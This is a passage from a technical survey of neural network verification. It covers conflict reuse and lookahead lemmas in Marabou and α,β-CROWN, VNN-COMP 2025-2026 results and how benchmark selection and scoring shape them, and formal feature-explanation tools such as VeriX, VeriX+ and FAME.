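α,β-CROWN turns conflicts into cutting planes with a method called BICCOS. Let r1 and r2 be 1 if the corresponding neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The conflict "z1 off and z2 on" then becomes the inequality r2 − r1 ≤ 0. The relaxation also allows values of r between 0 and 1, so the inequality can tighten the limits in cases where the verifier hasn't yet split either neuron. On the image benchmark oval22, Zhou and colleagues verified 20 properties with β-CROWN, 25 with BICCOS, and 27 with BICCOS and clipping, out of at most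 29 that could hold.

Verifiers normally discard these conflicts when a query ends, even if the next query concerns the same network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe a way to keep them for later queries. A conflict remains valid if the new query has the same output condition and its input region lies inside the old query's, because removing inputs cannot create a counterexample. The researchers added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier that runs on CPUs, and tested it on tasks that involve many related queries.

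The first test was to find, for each of 1,000 images, the largest perturbation radius at which a digit classifier remains robust. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and increased the number of images solved from 160 to 185, though most remained unsolved with either version. The second test used 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, in which Marabou repeatedly cut difficult input regions in half. Each half lies inside the original region, so all earlier conflicts remain valid. Reusing them cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92.

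The benefit for explanations was much smaller. Of 1,000 traffic-sign images, only 70 produced conflicts that later queries could use, and for these the average explanation shrank from 849 to 844 features. When an explanation tool successfully frees some features, its next query no longer lies inside the previous region, so the tool cannot reuse the conflicts found there.

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) look for conflicts before the search begins. Their method fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, quickly computing limits each time. If no counterexample can have the neuron in one state, the method records that it must be in the other. If fixing one neuron forces another, the method records the implication, such as "z1 off implies z2 off" in the clipping example. A SAT solver then combines these facts with conflicts found during the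 search, and the method also uses the facts to shorten later conflicts.

On the four-neuron network, the method would find that z1 cannot be on and z2 cannot be off. Only one pattern remains, and its limit of −1 proves the property. The tests take about as many calculations as the original search did, so such a small network gains nothing. On larger networks, a fact found once can remove cases throughout the search. Davis and Wu compared two verifiers with and without the method:

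| Verifier and benchmark | Properties proved without | Properties proved with | Timeouts without | Timeouts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, aircraft networks | 99 | 124 | 40 | 15 |
| Marabou, handwritten digits | 102 | 137 | 122 | 85 |
| Marabou, text classifiers | 242 | 266 | 238 | 235 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 9 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 18 | 16 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 35 | 33 |
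| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 26 | 22 |

The gains are much larger in Marabou than in α,β-CROWN. On the aircraft networks, Marabou's average time to prove a property fell from 142 to 76 seconds. The method does not help find counterexamples, and on the text classifiers Marabou found 575 with it and 596 without it. Davis and Wu attribute this to the changed search order, which can delay the case that contains the counterexample. On CIFAR CNN-B-Adv, the average number of cases fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds.

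### Cases, neurons and running time

The running time of branch and bound is the number of cases multiplied by the average time per case. The time to bound each case grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. That number depends on how often the bounds fail to decide a case, which must then be split.

The aircraft networks all have 300 ReLUs, so comparing results on them separates these two factors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests without clipping, the easier instances needed about 12,600 cases on average and took about a second. One harder instance needed 5,474,527 cases and 19 seconds, and another ran out of time. Complete clipping improved the limits without changing the networks or properties. With it, the harder instance that had finished needed 112,431 cases and 3.6 seconds, and the one that had run out of time needed 531,381 cases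 and 6.9 seconds.

Much larger networks can need far fewer cases. Davis and Wu report that the image networks in their α,β-CROWN tests have 14.4 million to 31.6 million parameters. On the TinyImageNet benchmark, Zhou and colleagues report an average of 831 cases per verified image with β-CROWN, and 118 with BICCOS and clipping. They also verified a controller for a simulated drone whose state is only six numbers. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took 2.6 billion cases and 58 hours, and complete clipping took 1.1 billion cases and 22 hours. The drone property covers a large range of positions and speeds, whereas each image property covers small changes to one picture.

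These counts are only roughly comparable, because α,β-CROWN splits the inputs for the drone and the neurons for the images. The image averages also exclude instances the verifier failed to solve. Ferrari and colleagues write that branch and bound works well on smaller networks with relatively few unstable neurons, but becomes less effective on larger networks and on networks that were not trained to make verification easier. With many unstable neurons, each split removes only a small part of the total error.

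The number of cases depends on the margin and the verifier as well as on the network, so the number of unstable neurons does not determine it either. The four-neuron network has two unstable neurons whatever the property. Proving that its output is below 0.5 takes no splits, because the first limit of 0 is enough. Proving that it is below −0.5 takes three cases with triangles alone, but no splits with clipping. The number of cases is known only once the verifier has finished.

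## What the verification competitions show

VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest, provides the most systematic record of what verifiers can do. At its seventh edition, in Lisbon in July 2026, the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes where most of the instances came from, how large the networks were and how each tool did. Readers can use its figures to estimate how much of the 94% is due to the choice of test problems.

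### Rules

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020, according to its organisers' website. Researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances, and teams enter verifiers. The time limits for all the instances in a benchmark are capped at a total of six hours, but two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded this, with totals of 11.5 and 15 hours. The average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds to an hour, depending on the benchmark.

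The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, or one with fewer virtual processors and a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a graphics processor.

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether the property holds or is violated. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a timeout scores zero, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight in the ranking as one of 1,080. When two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation must provide a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

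Proposers also supply a program that generates new instances from a random seed, and Kaulen and colleagues report that teams had to lock their tools' settings before seeing the final instances. A tool therefore can't store the answers in advance. Its developers can still tune it to the networks, because many benchmarks return every year. Both competition reports list reducing this tuning as an aim for future editions.

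### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table shows how many main-track instances each leading tool settled. The brackets give the number of properties that hold and the number violated. Vibecheck first took part in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (1,493 and 1,082) | 3,164 (1,982 and 1,182) |
| Vibecheck | – | 3,108 (1,947 and 1,161) |
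| NeuralSAT | 2,437 (1,382 and 1,055) | 2,637 (1,639 and 998) |
| PyRAT | 2,092 (1,074 and 1,018) | 2,679 (1,586 and 1,093) |

α,β-CROWN won both years. Its share of settled instances fell from 95.4% to 93.8%, but only because the main track became harder. Seven benchmarks moved up from the extended track, where α,β-CROWN had settled about 81% of the instances in 2025, and the organisers added a new one made of deliberately difficult queries. On the sixteen benchmarks that were in the main track both times, its share rose from 95.4% to 96.5%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where it went from 129 of 200 instances to 160.

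Two developers wrote Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines mostly known methods, including bound propagation, adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It came within 56 instances of the winner, so the high success rate doesn't depend on years of refining a single code base.

One entrant, SuperSimple, is useful as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds and optimised slopes. It never splits a query into cases, and it ran without a graphics processor. The next table compares it with α,β-CROWN on selected benchmarks.

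| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances in 2026 | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 | SuperSimple 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% | none |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
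| Indoor camera images (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% | 99% | none |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 100% | none |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 80% | 16.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 95.6% | 80% | none |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% | none |

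In these competitions, a network's number of parameters predicts very little about whether a verifier can settle queries about it. α,β-CROWN settled every query about a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of the queries about transformers with fewer than 80,000.

Counterexamples are also easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple settled at least one instance in 16 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 16, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,087 for α,β-CROWN, so a quick search finds nearly as many violations as the best tool. It proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,607 for α,β-CROWN.

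The traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks round their weights to plus or minus one, is an extreme case. α,β-CROWN settled 36 of its instances in 2026, all by finding violations. No tool proved any property of these networks in either year.

### The aircraft networks since 2017

The 45 aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex have been used as a test case the longest. The benchmark checks four of the original ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Each instance now has a limit of 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours.

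In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The property holds in each of the first 45 instances in the published list of running times, and PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds on each, excluding start-up. If the list follows the original numbering, these 45 are the queries about a distant, slow intruder, and Reluplex could not finish four of them.

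Faster hardware explains only part of this change. nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that runs on ordinary processors, settled all 186 instances in 2025. The networks and properties are the same as in 2017, so the long running times came from the early solvers, not from unavoidable difficulty in the instances. A query that no current tool can finish may also turn out to be easy for a later one.

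The aircraft benchmark is still not trivial. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, so at least 85 needed more than one round of bounds. But the networks have only five inputs, so verifiers can split the input box, which is inefficient for images.

### Easy instances in the totals

The safeNLP benchmark supplies 1,080 instances, or 40% of the main track in 2025 and 32% in 2026. Its networks are two small classifiers trained on sentences that a language model turned into lists of 30 numbers. One recognises people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other medical questions. Each input region is a box around rewordings of one sentence, and the property to verify is that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box.

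Each safeNLP classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, far smaller than the image networks in the same contest. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances in both years, with 20 seconds allowed for each. In 2026 it found 662 of them violated, and SuperSimple found counterexamples for the same number. SuperSimple also proved 161 of the 418 properties that hold, so at least 76% of the safeNLP instances need no case splitting.

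The safeNLP benchmark increases the 2026 totals but has little effect on α,β-CROWN's success rate. Without safeNLP, the share of instances α,β-CROWN settles falls from 93.8% to 90.9%. Its average is 93% when every benchmark has equal weight, as in the official ranking.

Other benchmarks combine a large network with a small or low-dimensional input region. The two-level lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and fast special-purpose verification algorithms exist for their architecture. SobolBox, a program that samples inputs and cannot prove anything, gave the right answer on all 32 instances. Another benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but the input region has five dimensions, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for random variation.

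In the MetaRoom benchmark, the input is a picture of a room, and the region covers what a camera would see if it moved very slightly. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 instances. A robot's camera moves far more than this between two frames, so the result is little evidence of how the solver would do on the regions a robotics engineer would care about.

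VGG-16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the competition. Stanley Bak proposed the benchmark to see how far verifiers scale. Some of its queries let a single pixel change, and others let all 150,528 input values change. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances in both years, proving 17 properties in 2025 and 18 in 2026. Neither report gives the perturbation radii or breaks down the results by number of pixels. When only one pixel can change, the input region has at most three dimensions, one for each colour value, and most of the network's neurons may not change state. The results therefore show that a verifier can handle a network of this size, but not that it can verify the network's robustness to ordinary image noise.

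The choice of networks also introduces selection. The CIFAR-100 benchmark originally had four models, but its proposers kept two medium-sized ones to reduce complexity. The vision transformers have two or three layers. Their designers made them narrower and replaced one standard component because transformers are difficult to verify. The object-detection benchmark keeps the output format of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, but replaces most of the network with a much smaller one.

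Voting could add a further bias, because a benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the tool teams vote for it, and teams may favor benchmarks their tools can solve. The 2025 results are consistent with this bias, since α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the main track and about 81% of the extended track. In 2026 the pattern reversed, and α,β-CROWN settled all 245 instances of the extended track. Four of the six extended benchmarks that year came only in a new file format, which some tools could not yet fully read. Teams may therefore have considered whether their tools could load a benchmark as much as whether they could solve it.

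### Hard instances in the totals

Proposers also remove easy queries. For CIFAR-100, they discarded every image that a plain version of linear bound propagation could verify, and kept about 18% of instances with known counterexamples to catch verifiers that give false proofs. With those images removed, SuperSimple found 33 counterexamples in this benchmark in 2026 but proved nothing, while α,β-CROWN found the same number and proved 127 properties. The success rate on randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images would be higher than the 80% in the table.

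The filter for the vision transformers removed easy cases of both kinds: images where a gradient search with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and images that simple bounds could verify. Neither method could settle the remaining cases, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and five others in the 2026 main track. This could be a conflict of interest, but the seven include some of the benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN does worst.

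A new benchmark from Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, shows how strongly selection can change a success rate. He took six image classifiers produced by certified training, which rewards a network for properties that a verifier can prove with little computation. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

| Data and perturbation radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
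|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 queries across the six networks and timed out on the other 2,994. The settled queries include unperturbed images that the network already misclassifies, where finding a violation requires no search. A stricter measure, which leaves out every query with a counterexample, gives a success rate of 89% (about 25,260 properties proved and 2,994 timeouts) across all six networks and 81% on the wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255.

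For the competition, Kaulen grouped the queries by running time and drew more from the slow groups. Of the 60 queries he chose, 18 had timed out at 1,000 seconds and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 (63%) with an average limit of six minutes. It had settled 95% in the full run on the same networks, and the choice of queries and the shorter limit caused the drop.

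The full run is the best evidence in either report about unfiltered queries, because it covers whole test sets. Its weakness is that the networks had certified training, which is meant to make verification easier. Certified training also reduces accuracy, as the 57% on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius shows. Timeouts were rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, but Kaulen tested each network at the radius it was trained for.

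### Wrong answers

The programs in the contest sometimes give wrong answers, although a complete verifier never should. The next table gives the number of main-track answers that the organisers counted as incorrect. The count includes violations reported without a valid counterexample, so not every incorrect answer is a false proof.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
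| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

Agate's developer attributes most of its total to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox reports that a property holds when it finds no violation in its samples, so it doesn't claim to be exact. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

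There are two columns for 2025 because the organisers scored the contest twice, after finding that rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one machine but not on another. The strict scoring counted a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran the network themselves. The tolerant scoring also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of a violation.

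Either setting can produce a wrong verdict. If a network's margin is 0.0000005, the property holds, but the tolerant setting would accept a false counterexample and penalise a correct proof. The strict setting can reject a real counterexample because the organisers' machine rounds the output differently.

The choice had large effects on some benchmarks. On safeNLP, 382 of SobolBox's claims that a property holds counted as correct under the strict setting and as wrong under the tolerant one. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported that 190 of 200 properties hold, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29. That makes 219 answers for 200 instances, so the tools contradicted each other on at least 19. Both received full credit under the strict setting, which ranked NNV first on the benchmark. The tolerant setting counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong and left it with no points on the benchmark.

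SoundnessBench tests verifiers with counterexamples hidden from the usual search methods. All 50 of its properties in 2025 were violated by design. NeuralSAT reported that 12 of them hold, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, reported that 18 do. These 30 false proofs also earned points under the strict setting, although the right answers were known in advance. Kaulen and colleagues say that future editions may use known answers directly.

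For 2026 the organisers changed the rule. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses points. The new rule avoids unfair penalties, but contradictory answers can still both count as correct. In a benchmark of 50 queries about cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and PyRAT found 17 counterexamples, so at least one query received both answers.

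Most claims that a property holds receive no independent check. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network once, but they can refute a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported in 2026 that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold. It received full credit, although no other tool proved more than 123 and ACT settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances. The benchmark's designers had removed every image on which their own search found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to reveal false proofs. ACT's 200 answers could all be correct, but the competition cannot confirm this.

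The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, the counts of properties that hold rely on the tools' own results. α,β-CROWN has a good record, with one wrong answer among the more than 5,700 instances it settled in the main track over two years.

### Instances that are hard for one tool only

An instance that one verifier fails to solve is often quick for another. For example, two of the aircraft queries in the 2026 list have the same number of neurons, and both properties hold. nnenum took 38.9 seconds on the first and 2.1 seconds on the second, while Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, took 21 seconds on the first and 50 on the second. NNV took 65 seconds on the first and ran out of time on the second, which α,β-CROWN finished in 2.5 seconds.

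Running several tools side by side can therefore settle more instances than running any one of them. In the MetaRoom benchmark of 2025, under the tolerant setting, PyRAT proved 95 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 94 and found 5 counterexamples. Together they settled all 100 instances, although neither settled more than 99 correctly on its own.

At the top of the ranking, however, the published totals leave little room for such gains. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled at least as many instances as every other tool on 22 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. The exceptions were TinyImageNet, where Vibecheck settled one more, and the vision transformers, where ACT settled more if its unconfirmed answers are counted. Two tools that each settle 160 instances may have settled different ones, so the totals can hide differences. But α,β-CROWN already combines several methods, including splitting on inputs,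 splitting on neurons, cutting planes and, for small networks, a general-purpose optimiser. Its developers choose among these for each benchmark, so α,β-CROWN is itself partly a collection of solvers.

This complicates any explanation based only on the instances, because a property such as the number of unstable neurons may predict difficulty for one program but not another.

### What remains after the corrections

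The table uses the 2026 figures to estimate roughly how much success remains without the easy cases. It starts with the properties that α,β-CROWN proved, leaving out all violations because a quick search finds most of them. Each later row removes one more group. The last column gives the number of instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle correctly, some of which may be violations.

| Instances included | Properties proved | Not settled |
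|---|---|---|
| Whole main track | 1,982 | 209 |
| Without safeNLP | 1,564 | 209 |
| Also without the seven benchmarks that include networks with six or fewer inputs | 1,070 | 208 |
| Also without three benchmarks built to test verifiers | 910 | 207 |
| Also without as many properties as SuperSimple proved in the remaining benchmarks | 691 | 207 |

The three benchmarks built to test verifiers are SAT ReLU, ReluSplitter and SoundnessBench. Their networks or properties do not come from ordinary training and use. The last row gives a minimum, because SuperSimple may have proved some instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle.

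About 690 proofs therefore remain, and α,β-CROWN succeeded on roughly three quarters of the instances in this group. The networks have from about 4,000 to 138 million parameters, and most have hundreds or thousands of inputs. The estimate understates the solver's performance in some respects, since a query with five inputs can still be difficult and the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks already excluded their easiest cases. It also overstates performance by including the tiny camera movements of MetaRoom, which account for 93 of the proofs.

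At least 335 of the 691 proofs concern networks trained on perturbed inputs (adversarial training) or with verification bounds included in the training. The contest provides much less evidence about large networks trained only for accuracy, at perturbation radii large enough to matter, so its results can't show whether verifiers would do well in those cases.

The remaining success is still far more than the size of the search space would suggest. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, each in at most 100 seconds and for a network with millions of parameters. The proposers had already removed every image that simple bounds could handle. The solver failed on 40 other images from the same benchmark, with the same two networks and time limit. Network size and the choice of benchmark cannot explain that difference, so it must come from the individual queries or how well they suit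 the solver.

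## How far exact explanation tools get on trained networks

Exact explanation tools have succeeded on much smaller networks than the verifiers in VNN-COMP have. The best-documented exact results come from networks with 20 ReLUs, and the tools that handle larger networks return explanations that may be longer than necessary.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic method, called the deletion algorithm, frees one feature at a time and fixes it again if the verifier finds a counterexample. Features that pass this test stay free during all later tests.

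The features have to be tested cumulatively because changing several together can change the prediction even when changing any one alone cannot. Suppose a classifier has three features between 0 and 1 and predicts class A whenever the score x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − 1.5 is above 0. For the input (1, 1, 1) the score is 2.5.

| Free features | Lowest possible score | Class A guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.5 | yes |
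| x2 | 1.5 | yes |
| x3 | 0.5 | yes |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 | yes |
| x1 and x3 | −0.5 | no |
| x2 and x3 | −0.5 | no |

Each feature passes the test on its own. A tool that ran three separate checks would therefore free all three features, but the input (0, 1, 0) has a score of −0.5. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that fixing features is safer than freeing them. A counterexample remains a counterexample when the region grows, so a tool can test many features in parallel against the same free set and fix all those that fail. With x3 free, for example, x1 and x2 both fail, and the tool can fix both at once.

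The order of the tests affects the result. If the tool starts with x1 and x2, it frees both and returns x3 as the explanation. If it starts with x3, it frees x3 and has to keep x1 and x2 fixed. Both explanations are minimal because neither can lose a feature and still be sufficient, but only the first is minimum, meaning it has the fewest features possible.

Tools therefore try to free unimportant features first. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) rank pixels by how much the network's confidence changes when each one is deleted or inverted on its own. On handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. Neither their tool, VeriX, nor any of its successors described below searches for a minimum explanation, which Wu and colleagues consider too difficult to compute for large models and inputs. Their success is therefore no evidence about that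 harder, Σ2-complete problem.

### Minimal explanations with Marabou

The first networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained were very small. Each had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished between two handwritten digits, according to Wu and colleagues.

VeriX extended exact explanations to all ten digits, traffic signs and images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. It uses the verifier Marabou and limits how much the pixels outside the explanation can change. With a limit of 5% of the pixel range, explaining a digit took 175 seconds on average. With a limit of 0.5%, explaining a traffic sign took 854 seconds and left 357 pixels in the explanation.

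Each call to Marabou had a limit of 300 seconds. If a call times out, VeriX keeps the feature fixed, so the explanation is still correct but may not be minimal. Timeouts must have been rare in these tests, because a full explanation took less than 300 seconds on average for a digit and less than 900 for a traffic sign.

Its successor, VeriX+, reduces the number of verifier calls by replacing the one-by-one pass with a binary search (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*). The tool checks whether it can free half of the remaining features together. If the verifier proves that it can, one call settles the whole batch. Otherwise, the tool splits the batch and tries again. Freeing a batch is safe because the verifier checks its features jointly. The binary search needs only two calls if every feature is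 irrelevant, but it takes more calls than the one-by-one pass if every feature is needed.

VeriX+ also makes each call faster. For ten classes, a call consists of up to nine checks, one for each rival class. VeriX+ checks the highest-scoring rival first because it is the most likely to produce a counterexample and end the call early. To order the pixels, it uses bound propagation to find, for each pixel, how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel changed.

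The table gives the average time and explanation size per image. The digit images have 784 pixels and the others have 1,024. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Network | Radius | VeriX time | VeriX+ time | VeriX pixels | VeriX+ pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 5% | 92 s | 28 s | 187 | 180 |
| Digits, convolutional | 5% | 439 s | 42 s | 106 | 101 |
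| Traffic signs, fully connected | 1% | 615 s | 150 s | 529 | 334 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1% | 1,898 s | 251 s | 569 | 356 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1% | 438 s | 239 s | 589 | 466 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1% | 1,617 s | 371 s | 665 | 554 |

A minimal explanation can still cover much of the image. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, it contains more than half of the pixels.

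These networks are also far too small for worst-case hardness to be a serious concern. The four networks for digits and traffic signs have only 20 ReLUs each, according to the layers Boumazouza and colleagues list. The fully connected digit network has about 8,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights between the pixels and the first ten neurons. Twenty ReLUs allow at most about a million activation patterns, and fixing a pattern reduces the problem to a linear program, so a solver could slowly check every pattern, regardless of the number of pixels.

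Marabou does far better than that, averaging about 0.12 seconds per call in the one-by-one pass on the fully connected digit network. But the search space here is small, so we can't infer much from this result about how explanation tools cope with an astronomically large one.

The averages exclude images on which the network is robust at the chosen radius, because their explanations are empty. This removes the easiest cases, but the ordinary digit network had few of them, since only 4% of correctly classified images were robust at a radius of 5%. Adversarial training raised that share to 52% and shortened the average explanation for the remaining images from 177 pixels to 128.

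### Larger networks, weaker guarantees of minimality

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) explain larger networks by first shrinking them. Their tool merges neurons that behave similarly in the queried region and adds an interval that covers the resulting error. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. If the predicted class still has the highest score in the worst case of that range, the features held fixed also guarantee the original network's prediction.

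If the abstract network gives no guarantee, the tool takes a counterexample from it and runs the original network on that input. If the original network's prediction changes, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the tool splits some merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each step until it reaches the full network.

Bassan and colleagues tested this on three networks. Two of them use sigmoid neurons instead of ReLUs; a sigmoid's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The table compares the deletion algorithm with and without abstraction. The last two columns give the explanation size for each version with a time limit of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

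| Data | Weights | Radius | Time without | Time with | Pixels without | Pixels with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 400,000 | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 600,000 | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

The networks are much larger than those in the VeriX+ tests, but the radii for digits and CIFAR-10 are smaller. The CIFAR-10 radius was set to 0.001 because the network was not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is less than the smallest possible difference between two such images. For traffic signs, even the faster version took nearly three hours per image.

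Heuristic tools are much faster but rarely find a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction. Anchors, which tests candidate explanations by sampling, took about half a second per digit. The pixels it chose guaranteed the prediction for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Bassan and colleagues also prove that their method returns a minimal explanation, but the proof relies on the last check, on the full network, always being conclusive. They describe verification as enclosing the output with bounds on the approximation error, and such bounds can be inconclusive. A feature may then stay fixed without having been shown to be necessary. The explanations are still sound, but whether they are minimal depends on how precise the verifier is.

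A verifier that leaves some queries undecided can make explanations much longer. Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou with DeepPoly, which only propagates bounds and never splits a query. The average explanation for digits grew from 181 to 331 pixels. For traffic signs, where the radius was ten times smaller, the average grew only from 357 to 385 pixels.

### FAME and the limit of exact methods

FAME, the tool from Boumazouza and colleagues, uses inexact bounds by design. For each rival class, it computes a linear upper limit on how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score. At the original image, this limit should be below zero, and its distance from zero is how much it can rise before the bound no longer rules out a change in prediction. FAME also computes the most that each feature can raise the limit by changing. It can free any set of features whose maximum increases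 add up to no more than that distance for every rival class. One calculation covers the whole set, including interactions, because the limit holds when all the features change together.

The three-feature classifier works in the same way. Its limit is 2.5 and its features would use 1, 1 and 2 of it if freed, so freeing those that use the least first leaves only x3 fixed. With a single rival class, this rule always frees as many features as the linear limit allows. With several rivals, a feature may use little of one rival's limit and much of another's, and choosing the largest set is itself NP-hard. FAME instead uses a greedy rule. For each feature, it finds the largest share of any rival's limit that the feature would use, then frees the feature for which this share is smallest. In a single round, the greedy rule left at most about nine more features in the average explanation than an exact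 optimiser did, and was roughly ten times faster.

If all pixels can change at once, the linear limits may be too loose to leave any budget for freeing pixels. FAME therefore computes the limits for regions where only a limited number of pixels can differ from the original. It frees a batch of pixels, recomputes the limits and repeats. Marabou can then try to remove more pixels from the explanation, which makes it truly minimal if every call returns a definite answer.

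| Network | VeriX+ | FAME with bounds only | FAME followed by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

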